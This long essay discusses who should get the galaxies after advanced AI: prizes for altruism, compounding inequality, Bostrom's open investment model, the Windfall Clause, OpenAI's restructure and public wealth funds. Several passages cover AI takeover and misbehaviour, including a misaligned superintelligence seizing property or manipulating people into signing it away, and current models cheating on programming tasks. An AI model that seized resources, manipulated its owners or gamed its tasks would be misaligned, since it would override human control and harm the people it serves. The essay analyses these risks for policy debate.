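An announced prize would weaken that evidence. Ten per cent of the reachable galaxies is two billion, so if a million people qualified, each would get 2,000 galaxies, plus about 2.2 from an equal division of the rest. Giving up $2 million would then look like an excellent investment. The post objects that such a scheme would be unusually easy to "Goodhart", which means that people would chase whatever measure of altruism the judges used and neglect altruism itself. It also predicts that people who fear permanent inequality will accumulate wealth before they gamble on a prize for goodness.

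Judges could count only what people did before anyone proposed the prize. That would prevent gaming, but the prize would then have no effect on future conduct, and the next few years may matter most. Superintelligent judges might be better at telling sincere people from opportunists. In the discussion of *ai 2040 plan a*, someone replying on the team's behalf wrote that the epilogue sketches what solutions might look like, and that in practice people should mostly be handing such questions to the AIs by then.

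The harm from people gaming the prize depends on its purpose. If it is meant to give good people what they deserve, opportunists who win it defeat that purpose. If it is meant to make the transition safer, motives matter less, since a safety test that someone runs in the hope of winning a galaxy can still find a dangerous flaw. But people would then prefer good deeds that judges can see, such as publishing a warning, over ones that may leave no evidence, such as privately persuading an employer to cancel a dangerous training run.

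## Letting present property carry over

If nobody chooses a rule for space, property law will still exist. People who own things when advanced AI arrives would keep them, and whoever could pay for probes would get the galaxies. Shares in AI companies would probably matter most, because those companies would own the machines that do the work.

But nobody owns a galaxy yet, so the rule must also specify how present wealth becomes a claim to one. If no one has the authority to sell galaxies, rich people can only buy more and faster probes, and the rule becomes first possession with an advantage for the rich. If a state or an international body sells them, rich people outbid everyone else. But the seller could divide the proceeds equally, as Steiner's fund would, leaving poor people with much more than they would get under first possession.

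### How holdings compound

The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit, because rich people save more than poor people and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. So far, capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive besides labour) has needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. When rich people pile up capital, each unit therefore earns less and wages rise. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.
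2. Machines that can do all work remove this limit. Robots stay useful as they multiply, and the share of income that goes to their owners rises towards 100%.
3. Income then becomes about as unequal as the ownership of productive capital.
4. People who save more or earn higher returns pull further ahead. Nobody can catch up by working or founding a company, because AI does both jobs better.

The third step already implies extreme inequality. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel think it is well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of that stock and the poorer half own 1%. Much of what poorer people own is housing, which doesn't help build robots.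 Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

The fourth step makes the gap grow. If person *i* earns a return *r*ᵢ each year and reinvests a fraction *s*ᵢ of it, their wealth after *t* years is

$$W_i(t) = W_i(0)\,(1 + s_i r_i)^t.$$

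Suppose an investor owns 1% of all capital and everyone earns 20% a year on their capital. She reinvests 90% of her return and everyone else reinvests 80%, so her wealth grows by 18% a year and theirs by 16%.

| Years after full automation | Her part of all capital |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5.3% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 300 | 63% |
| 500 | 98% |

This assumes that she or her heirs keep saving for centuries, uninterrupted by taxes, war or an heir who overspends. Trammell and Patel expect families to use trusts more to stop heirs from spending the money. They also expect rich people to get better returns, since many fast-growing companies sell shares only to large private investors. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

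The date of the division would therefore matter a lot, because waiting favours whoever saves most under this rule. If galaxies went on sale ten years after full automation, the investor could buy little more than her original 1%. If humanity first spent 500 years thinking about the division, almost none of the galaxies would be lost to the delay, and she could buy nearly all of them.

The sale would also be hard to undo. Natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income today, so someone can be very rich without owning any land. Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise to 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Machines would then be easy to make but places to put them scarce, so whoever had bought the matter and energy would receive nearly all the income.

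Trammell and Patel's remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital. Full automation would make such a tax easier to justify, because nobody would need a reward for working, but harder to collect. If returns reached 100% a year, an investor could have most of her capital in a low-tax country within about a year just by reinvesting her returns there. Capital might even move to outer space, where no country has jurisdiction. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) rightly treats the claim about labour's share and the claim about the tax as separate, since labour's share could fall to zero without a capital tax being the only remedy. Trammell and Patel mention others, such as requiring rich people to spend a minimum amount.

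Galaxies would be easier to tax than factories in one respect, because owners couldn't respond to the tax by moving them to a lower-tax jurisdiction or making fewer of them. But, as with Lowe's rent, a government would have to collect most of the money before the probes left.

### What the forecast takes for granted

Patel summed up the essay by saying that full automation will probably leave the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors in control of all the galaxies. Once the premises are in place, this is little more than arithmetic. But it needs a lot of premises, and the essay argues for only some of them:

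- AI and robots can replace all labour, and large fortunes earn higher returns.
- Humanity survives, and the world is stable enough for fortunes to last.
- Humans, rather than AIs, own most of the capital.
- The owners can still make sensible decisions, although AIs think far better than they do.
- Governments don't redistribute much.
- Everyone respects property of any size, however far away it is.

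The premise about human ownership is one of the weakest. A commenter on the essay argues that AIs will probably end up with the capital, because rapid change will create new kinds of capital and AIs will know more about them than human investors do. Compounding makes this worse, because the patient investor in the table could be an AI, which needs no house and might reinvest almost everything it earns. Humans' share of the total could then become tiny even if they kept all the money they had.

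The forecast also assumes that property will be protected and that it won't be redistributed, and these premises are hard to combine. A government strong enough to protect one family's title to a billion galaxies is probably strong enough to tax the family, and voters would have an obvious reason to want it to. If the government is too weak to tax the family, it's unclear who would protect the title. The forecast is most plausible if someone powerful wants to enforce property rights but not redistribute property, which could happen if the owners control the government.

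Distance makes enforcement harder still. Forethought notes that if someone seizes an occupied galaxy, the inhabitants of nearby galaxies may not find out for millions of years. A deed registered on Earth would therefore be worth something only if the AIs on the probes honoured it.

The blogger Scott Alexander takes frozen inequality seriously but doubts that it will happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he calls government intervention "pretty likely", partly because voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of growth may feel differently about immortal ones who no longer contribute to it. He adds that 3,000 billionaires can't fill a galaxy of 400 billion stars alone. They would have to attract settlers, perhaps by offering good terms, or create new people, whom they might treat well. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*,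 he describes capture by oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance for everyone.

### Bostrom's open investment model

The best argument for dividing resources according to present ownership is that the institutions for it already exist. Courts, stock exchanges and company law have been in use for centuries, while a new world body for AI would be untested. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes building on these institutions by letting people all over the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. There could be one such company or several, and their home government would regulate them.

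Bostrom's main argument is that shared ownership changes incentives. Politicians, business leaders and foreign states that own part of a company lose money if someone seizes it, so they have a reason to defend every owner's share. A rival country that can buy into the leading project also has a little less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

Profit and control needn't go together. In Bostrom's example, all shares earn the same profit, but they carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Anyone in the world could buy the first kind. The other two might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties could receive the most powerful ones. Suppose the company issued them in these proportions:

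| Class | Votes per share | Part of the profit | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

The holders of 1% of the profit would then control the company. Bostrom's vote counts are only illustrative, and he would prefer both profit and votes to be widely spread. But the example shows that the right to buy might mean little if the company's AI ended up deciding who gets the galaxies. The holders of class A shares would own most of the company, but the holders of class C shares could decide whether that ownership entitled class A holders to anything in space.

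The company's home government could tax it, block dangerous products, stop the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, and insist on vetting staff. In return, the government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and regulate the company's products at home. They could also seize any of the company's data centres on their territory if the home government broke its promises. Bostrom also suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that any two thirds of them acting together could halt the company's data centres.

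The promise not to tax would reassure investors, but it could also rule out the remedy that Trammell and Patel think necessary. It would still allow a normal profits tax, but a steep tax on the largest holdings, introduced after they had become enormous, is close to what the promise is meant to exclude. To keep both the promise and the steep tax, a government would have to announce the tax before people bought their shares.

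The plan may also do little to slow a race. Bostrom admits that the chance to invest isn't currently enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, partly because the United States might refuse to sell them the resulting AI. If investors expected their shares to entitle them to galaxies, they would put more money into AI companies, which could speed up development.

Bostrom means the plan mainly for the period before superintelligence and says that governance may need fundamental changes after that. The plan would settle who has money and influence when people start to decide who should own the universe, but he isn't proposing that shareholders should own it.

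### People with nothing to invest

Bostrom compares his plan for open investment with a project owned by the American government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He calculates that the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96 if all Americans had equal stakes and everyone else had none. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, so open investment is somewhat more equal by this measure.

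The Gini coefficient doesn't show how large the biggest shares would be, though. Under the national project, every American would have about 24 times an equal share. Under open investment, the richest 1% of people, who own almost half the world's wealth, would average nearly 50 times an equal share if they bought shares in proportion to their wealth, and a few would have vastly more. The median person in the world would get nothing from the national project and very little from open investment. Equal shares for everyone would have a Gini coefficient of zero, but Bostrom objects that the people who hold power and money now may never agree to ideals of that sort.

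Shares might be surprisingly cheap before the division. Suppose a company is worth $10 trillion, eventually gets all 20 billion reachable galaxies and never issues more shares. An equal share for one of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost about $1,220 and entitle its owner to 2.4 galaxies. Even $100 would buy a fifth of a galaxy. A country of 50 million people could buy an equal share for every citizen for $61 billion, and even India could do the same without exceeding Bostrom's 20% limit.

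But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and people in poor countries have more urgent uses for $1,220. The low price also depends on most buyers not believing that shares will turn into galaxies. If they came to believe it, rich people would bid up the price, and poor people could no longer afford an equal share. Open purchase would therefore help people with little money most when hardly anyone believes it, which is also when governments have the least reason to buy shares for them.

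Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have little influence per person, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for people who can't buy their own, and let those people vote on how to use the shares. This could help a lot, but it makes each person's stake depend on having a competent and honest buyer. Taxes would help less, since most of the revenue would go to the country where the company is incorporated.

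Generosity could make up for some of this. Bostrom notes that if one owner of 1,000 galaxies gave away one of them, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems without having invested anything. But he warns that philanthropists may behave differently after such a transformation. Someone who depends on a gift also has no claim if the owner changes their mind.

Saving a basic income wouldn't close the gap. In an Astral Codex Ten example, money grows a thousandfold in the first year after superintelligence, and everyone receives $50,000. Someone who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later, but a billionaire would have a trillion dollars, still 40,000 times as much. People born later would miss that year of growth.

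### Would property survive?

All of this assumes that property titles will still be honored after superintelligence. In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen argued in *on owning galaxies* that they almost certainly won't be. Property rights are entries in databases, he says, and they last only while someone with enough power enforces them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had more military power. A superintelligence with goals of its own could take the universe, and would have no reason to give it to humans because they own shares. Several such AIs might agree to respect one another's property, but the agreement wouldn't include humans. Even an AI that formally respected contracts could persuade people to sign everything away.

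Lermen thinks a well-aligned AI would be no better for shareholders. If it cared about humanity, it would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived.

His argument about hostile AIs is strongest if one AI can take everything at no risk. If many AIs need a working property system, stealing could do them more harm. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes giving AIs property. He argues that expropriation is unattractive even when it is easy, because once it becomes normal, everyone fears being next. Salib and Goldstein (2026) likewise argue that AIs and humans would have less reason to destroy each other if AIs could make contracts, own property and go to court.

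Assadi's proposal works only if AIs see theft from humans as a threat to themselves. An AI might see it that way if it expects newer models to overtake it, because it would then be rich but weak, as humans are now expected to become. But AIs could also distinguish clearly between their own property and ours, just as governments have often taken property from one ethnic or religious group while protecting everyone else's. And if the proposal succeeded, AIs would be free to save and reinvest like any other investor, so humans might keep their property and still be outbid for nearly every galaxy.

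Lermen's argument about well-aligned AIs is incomplete. A benevolent AI could have good reasons to leave people their homes and savings, such as keeping promises and not upsetting plans people have built their lives around. These reasons don't apply to distant galaxies, because nobody has made a home in one or been promised one. An AI could therefore let every shareholder keep their money and still divide the galaxies equally.

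Alexander replies to Lermen that there is a third possibility, in which an AI follows its specification, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. He agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. He also thinks companies are unlikely to build an AI that is good and therefore redistributes everything, since that would be very hard and they have no reason to try. He expects the specification to keep resembling instructions to a good remote worker: serve the users, obey national law, and defer to some corporate board, with the government added later. There may not be time to replace these instructions before superintelligence arrives. Politicians would then ask their AIs how to get through the transition safely, and the new order would develop from the old one, perhaps with money still in use. He defends this only as one of many possible scenarios.

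The weakest point is the assumption that an AI would follow the document. Critics point out that current models cheat on programming tasks, and Lermen argues that training a chatbot to follow rules doesn't give a superintelligence the goal of following them. Alexander concedes that no current method of alignment generalizes fully, but says that if humanity survives, someone will have found one that does. That is a fair reply, because everyone asking who gets the galaxies has already assumed that AI won't simply take them, but it doesn't show that the method that works will leave existing owners in place.

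Lermen also notes that OpenAI's specification tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, which seems to conflict with the idea that they will uphold property. This objection is weaker, because an AI can respect property rights without enforcing them, as most people do. The conflict becomes a problem only once AIs have replaced the police and someone has to tell them whose titles to enforce.

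Alexander thinks it would be hard for a few people to secretly change the AI's instructions, because the chief executive would need the alignment team's help and everyone involved would have to keep the plan from the government. He compares it to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison patients he dislikes, and notes that several of OpenAI's alignment researchers have already quit and founded competitors. His critics answer that Stalin gained power by appointing loyal people, and that even if a leader couldn't cheat his own company, everyone in it might work together to cheat the rest of the world.

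Shareholders could lose control without any conspiracy. They elect a board, which appoints managers, who approve the specification, which the AI then has to follow. If each of these four steps independently had an 80% chance of working, all four would work only 41% of the time. The board and managers would also have good reasons to cut the shareholders out. In his earlier essay, Alexander observed that companies want AIs to obey the company and governments want them to obey the government, and neither instruction mentions shareholders. He suggested that if the two disagree, a polite letter from the White House might be enough to settle which one an AI obeys.

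Alexander thinks money might survive anyway, because whoever takes control will need help from people who are already powerful, and many of them are rich. This seems plausible, but it doesn't show that the largest shareholders will get the most galaxies. A small group dividing the universe might just as easily give each member an equal part. One commenter argues that a board could use shareholdings as a natural way to divide the gains, but puts the chance of that at only about 1% or 2%.

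Shareholders would also gain less from Alexander's scenario than it first appears. An AI that upheld existing property law would also uphold taxes and the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty probably bars companies from owning galaxies, so owning shares in a company wouldn't give anyone a share of a galaxy. Governments would have to change the law before anyone could buy one, and they could attach any conditions to the sale.

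## Pledges by AI companies to share a windfall

Under existing property rules, most of the profits from AI would go to shareholders, but a company can promise in advance to give some of its profits away. Most such promises concern a windfall, meaning AI profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world's output. A company with profits on that scale could probably afford to launch probes, so its promises might affect who gets the stars. The promises made so far also show what can happen to early commitments when they become expensive to keep.

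### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed proposal comes from O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*. A company that signs the clause agrees by contract to donate part of any windfall for the benefit of humanity. The rates work like income tax brackets, but they depend on the company's yearly profit before tax as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

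| Profit as a percentage of world output | Rate on the profit within this bracket |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

If a company's profit is *p* per cent of world output, it owes *D*(*p*) per cent of world output, where

$$D(p)=\begin{cases}0 & p\le 0.1\\ 0.01\,(p-0.1) & 0.1<p\le 1\\ 0.009+0.2\,(p-1) & 1<p\le 10\\ 1.809+0.5\,(p-10) & p>10.\end{cases}$$

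O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they assume world output will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would pay nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the last $2.32 trillion. It would owe $24.12 billion plus $464 billion, or $488.12 billion, which is just under 10% of its profit. Shared equally among today's 8.2 billion people, that would be about $60 each.

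Larger windfalls would pay much more. With world output at roughly its present $120 trillion, the schedule gives:

| Profit as a percentage of world output | Part of the profit owed | Amount per living person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | $1.30 |
| 2% | 10.5% | $31 |
| 10% | 18% | $265 |
| 50% | 44% | $3,200 |

The schedule is only an illustration, and no major AI company has publicly signed one. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profit exceeded 0.1% of world output. OpenAI would owe nothing today, since it was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, which would fall below the first threshold even if all of it were profit.

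### The cost of signing early

Signing a pledge should cost a company little while a windfall is unlikely and far off. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion by 2060, and assume that it would then owe $488 billion every year forever. They discount future payments by 10% a year, roughly what internet companies pay for capital, and get an expected cost of about $649 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead, gave in cash that year.

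The formula multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. The usual method divides by 1.1 instead, which raises the cost to about $1.1 billion. The clause still looks affordable, because $1.1 billion is the cost of the whole commitment, while the figure for Gilead's donations is for a single year.

But the cost rises quickly as a windfall gets closer. If a company had a 20% chance of reaching the same profits in ten years, the expected cost would be about $414 billion, or roughly $600 billion in today's money. For comparison, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). The clause would still take less than a tenth of the windfall, but directors would be giving up expected profits that investors had already paid for.

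Signing also has benefits, and most of them come before the costs. A company might have better relations with its staff, customers and governments for decades before it owes anything. However, managers who expect a windfall soon have the most reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore treat a signature as evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon, so the companies most willing to sign may be the least likely to pay.

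*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a windfall clause to an earlier model of competition to build transformative AI and finds that it could make the competition safer. If the winner must give part of its profits to good causes, losing is less bad for the other companies, so they have less reason to skimp on safety. In the model, companies often gain by joining, and often become more willing to accept a strong clause as they learn who is ahead. But the model allows only one winner, and companies that care little about good causes would have less reason than others to slow down.

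### How the promise could fail

Directors have a duty to act in the interests of shareholders, who might sue them for giving away trillions. O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause would survive under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there ask whether a decision was reasonable when the directors made it. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million, and the options later brought him more than $5.3 billion. The grant was reasonable at the time, although it would have been absurd if anyone had known how much the options would bring him.

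This reasoning protects a company that signs early much better than one that signs when the windfall is near. Shareholders would also have only about three years after the signing to challenge it. The law elsewhere is less clear. *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause* began to examine several other common-law countries, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

A company could also try to avoid paying by moving its profits to subsidiaries, but the contract can count those profits too. Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed wouldn't help much, because the sale price would count as profit. It is harder to stop a company from keeping its profits low by spending heavily on equipment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments on the company's stock market value instead, which managers can't push down without upsetting shareholders. But the company might then owe money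 in a year without profits. The contract should also require the company to make the promised payments rather than pay compensation for breaking the promise. A court might base compensation on what the promise seemed to be worth at signing, which could make breaking it very cheap.

A state might take the windfall before a company can share it. Huge profits and mass unemployment would create strong pressure to tax AI companies or seize their assets, and a private contract can't override a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues see this pressure as a reason for companies to sign, since sharing the gains voluntarily might calm the public. But they admit that signing could also make a company a target for nationalization. In an earlier paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest excusing a company from some of its payments if the combined burden of taxes and the clause becomes too heavy. That is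 fair to the company, but a national tax would mostly benefit that country's citizens, so people elsewhere could lose nearly everything the clause had promised them.

The company might also be too powerful for any court to control. It could bribe or threaten judges, or use its own AI to find loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that whoever distributes the money should have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court. That would help only while courts could still enforce their decisions.

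Nobody has settled who should receive the money. It could go to states or to individuals, in equal amounts or to the poorest first. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a fund in which experts choose the projects that improve welfare most, and note that some health programmes do more good per dollar than giving people cash. They also sketch the Windfall Trust, which comes close to a universal basic income. The Trust is designed only to receive the money, so a company would have to pay it only after signing a contract to do so.

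Even a willing donor may fail to give if there is no suitable recipient. In 1946 Union Minière, a Belgian company that had made a fortune mining uranium in the Congo for the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare there. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The people of the Congo had no claim of their own to the money, so his refusal was final.

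### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI went further than most companies by building a limit on investors' profits into its structure. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. Microsoft could therefore receive at most $100 billion from its first $1 billion investment.

The cap was a binding term, but the parties could change it. In late 2024, investors provided another $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a business without profit caps, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. OpenAI then negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for almost a year. Fortune (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general had issued a "statement of no objection". OpenAI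 completed the change in October 2025.

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes what replaced the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. All owners now hold ordinary shares whose value can rise without limit. The foundation also has a warrant, which will entitle it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

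A simple example shows what the foundation gained and lost. Suppose the caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. If we ignore the warrant and any new shares, the foundation gets:

| Total paid to all owners | Under the cap | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
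| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the foundation if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if there is a windfall. The warrant could make up some of the difference, but OpenAI's description doesn't include a formula for how many shares the foundation would get. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. In his own post, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he added that he didn't expect the company to honour the warrant. The example supports his concern about a windfall, though the foundation's smaller share of ordinary stock is also much less likely to end up worthless than its earlier claim.

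The foundation's shares give a stronger assurance than a pledge would because it already owns them. It also appoints the company's directors and can replace them. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times. The $167 billion includes $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

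But owning the shares doesn't commit the foundation to giving any particular amount to any particular person. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by December 2026 the foundation had approved another $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The approved grants come to about 0.6% of its holdings at the end of 2025. It may spend much more later, but a farmer in Kenya, for example, couldn't demand any of the money.

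### The pledges of Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has taken the Giving What We Can pledge to give away 10% of his wealth, as Astral Codex Ten mentions. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of theirs. These are moral commitments that no court would enforce. The Founders Pledge, by contrast, binds entrepreneurs to give part of the proceeds when they sell their shares, though they owe nothing if they never sell.

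A promise to give away wealth could cover more than a promise to share profits. If a founder owned a galaxy of 100 billion stars and counted it as wealth, a tenth of it would be more than one star for every living person. Astral Codex Ten jokes that the worst outcome for a well-off reader is therefore to own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. But the 10% pledge doesn't entitle that reader to a moon, since Amodei could keep it by giving the full 10% to a few causes. The founders also made these pledges about fortunes on Earth.

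### Public funds and dividends

Governments could share the gains without waiting for companies to volunteer. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, compare the main schemes by how much control they give citizens over the capital that earns the income:

| Scheme | What citizens receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
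| Philanthropy | gifts | the owners |
| Universal basic income | cash | the owners, whom the state can tax and regulate |
| Sovereign wealth fund | dividends or public services | the state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | shares of their own | citizens, as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | particular machines that they can shut down | citizens, directly |

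Control matters because a cash payment depends on the state's willingness to collect and distribute the money. Workers can strike today, but they would lose that power if their labour became worthless. A kill switch would restore some of it by letting citizens turn off machines. Trammell and Ho warn that this could be immensely dangerous if done badly, and offer the idea mainly to show how far direct control could go.

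Trammell and Ho think cash payments could work. Rich countries already support elderly and disabled people whose labour isn't considered very valuable, and citizens who wanted more security could use the cash to buy shares. The case for giving people shares directly is that many might otherwise save too little, and that a few owners with vast numbers of machines could threaten everyone else. Philanthropy ranks lowest on control, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

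OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in April 2026. Ziady, citing the Financial Times, reports that by July it was discussing a plan for leading American AI companies to place 5% of their shares in a fund modelled on Alaska's. The talks were early and the plan might have needed an act of Congress, so nobody was committed to it. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. The $125 is the value of the shares, not a yearly payment, and people in other countries would have received nothing.

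The AI 2040 scenario includes much larger payments. In it, as Astral Codex Ten describes, AI takes over most white-collar jobs and voters approve a citizen's dividend that starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, which amounts to doubling every four months. The dividend rises with the production of computing power, and the amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 340 million Americans would take $544 trillion a year, more than four times what the world now produces. The scenario describes what good policy might achieve and is not a forecast. The dividend doesn't settle who owns the galaxies, which AI 2040 would allocate separately by auction.

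### Income from companies and control over stars

All these promises and schemes would distribute money or company stock, neither of which automatically gives people a say over the stars. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause distributes profits from AI but not control of it. For payments in stock, they recommend non-voting shares.

Profit is an especially poor measure of what a company gains in space. A company could spend its whole income on probes, report little profit and end up with billions of galaxies. It might never sell anything from them. A clause requiring it to share half of its profits would then give others almost nothing.

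Money could help people acquire stars if someone auctioned them, but a windfall company might still outbid everyone else. If its profit were half of world output, the clause would take about 22% of world output and leave the company with 28%, so the recipients together would have less to bid with than the company.

Shares in the company would work better, because they would remain valid wherever the company moved its business. But once the probes had left for distant galaxies, neither a shareholder vote nor a kill switch on Earth could control what happened there.

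### Terms for a pledge that covers space

A pledge about space would therefore have to name the resources themselves. It should cover sunlight and material in the solar system as well as distant galaxies. It should also apply to anything that the company, its subsidiaries, its owners or its AIs acquire. Otherwise, a founder could avoid the pledge by setting up a separate company to launch space probes.

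The trigger for the pledge should be an event such as capturing a set fraction of the Sun's light or preparing to launch beyond the solar system, rather than profit. The company would have to transfer the promised shares before launch and include the terms in every probe's instructions.

The pledge would also have to state how much people get and in what unit. If the Windfall Clause's brackets applied to galaxies instead of profits, a company that claimed all 20 billion galaxies would owe about 47%, or 1.1 galaxies for each living person, compared with 2.4 under an equal division. But the company could meet that obligation by handing over the smallest and most distant galaxies, so the pledge should measure value or let someone other than the company choose which galaxies people receive.

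A pledge also needs to define what right the recipients receive and who they are, including whether AIs and copies of people count and what happens to people born later. People who held title to galaxies could decide for themselves how to use them, whereas a promise to use galaxies "for the benefit of humanity" would let the company decide what benefits people.

The Outer Space Treaty probably bars companies from owning stars, so a company probably has no right to give any away. For now, the most useful pledge may be to claim no more than a stated fraction of space resources, launch nothing beyond the solar system without international agreement, and accept a fair public division if states later adopt one. A company would give up little by making that pledge today, since it doesn't own any galaxies.

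A pledge to share space resources must specify who can enforce it and who can change it. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's idea that a charity could give an outside party the contractual right to monitor its managers and sue them. A space pledge could give that right to several independent bodies in different countries and require all of them to approve any amendment. OpenAI's investors helped end the company's profit cap by making new funding conditional on removing it. Under such a rule, they would also have had to persuade people whose only job was to protect the beneficiaries.

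## People or states as holders of shares

Any public division of space would probably need a treaty between states. The states could give every person a share, or they could keep the shares for themselves. If they kept them, a citizen might get a vote on how her government uses the national share, or she might get nothing.

### The case for states

The practical case is strong. About two hundred governments can negotiate with each other, and 8.2 billion people can't. States have courts to record a claim and armies to defend it, and they usually outlive their citizens. The Outer Space Treaty already treats the freedom to explore and use space as a right of states, as Martinez and Johnson point out in *Is space a Global Common?*

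States can also make decisions that people can't make separately. Suppose most citizens of a country want to leave all its galaxies wild. They can vote to do so if the country holds the galaxies as one share, but if each citizen owns 2.4 galaxies, those in the majority can protect only their own.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls treats peoples as the parties to international justice and gives self-government a central place. A liberal people has a government under its citizens' control, sympathies that unite its members, and a moral character. It offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them even when breaking them would benefit it. Rawls avoids the word "states" because states have traditionally claimed the right to go to war for their own interests and to treat their own populations as they like, and he grants peoples neither right.

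Rawls uses the veil of ignorance twice. First, citizens choose principles for their own society. Then representatives of whole peoples choose principles for dealing with one another, without knowing their own people's population, territory, natural wealth or strength. Rawls expects the representatives to agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, honour human rights and help societies too burdened to maintain a decent government. They wouldn't agree to maximize total welfare, since no people would accept hardship merely because another people gained more from it.

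Rawls admits that borders are historically arbitrary but thinks they are useful, because land tends to deteriorate unless someone is responsible for it and bears the loss if they neglect it. He also thinks a people that ruins its land shouldn't be able to make up for it by taking someone else's. This is a good reason to give each galaxy a definite owner, but the owner could just as well be an individual. The argument is also weaker for galaxies where nobody lives yet, since neglecting them deprives nobody of a home.

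### The case for individuals

The philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge applied Rawls's earlier theory of justice to the whole world. In their view, claims ultimately belong to individuals, and states matter only because of what they do for individuals. If the veil of ignorance hides people's class and talents because they did nothing to deserve them, it should also hide their nationality, since nobody chooses where to be born. Everyone in the world would then choose principles of justice together.

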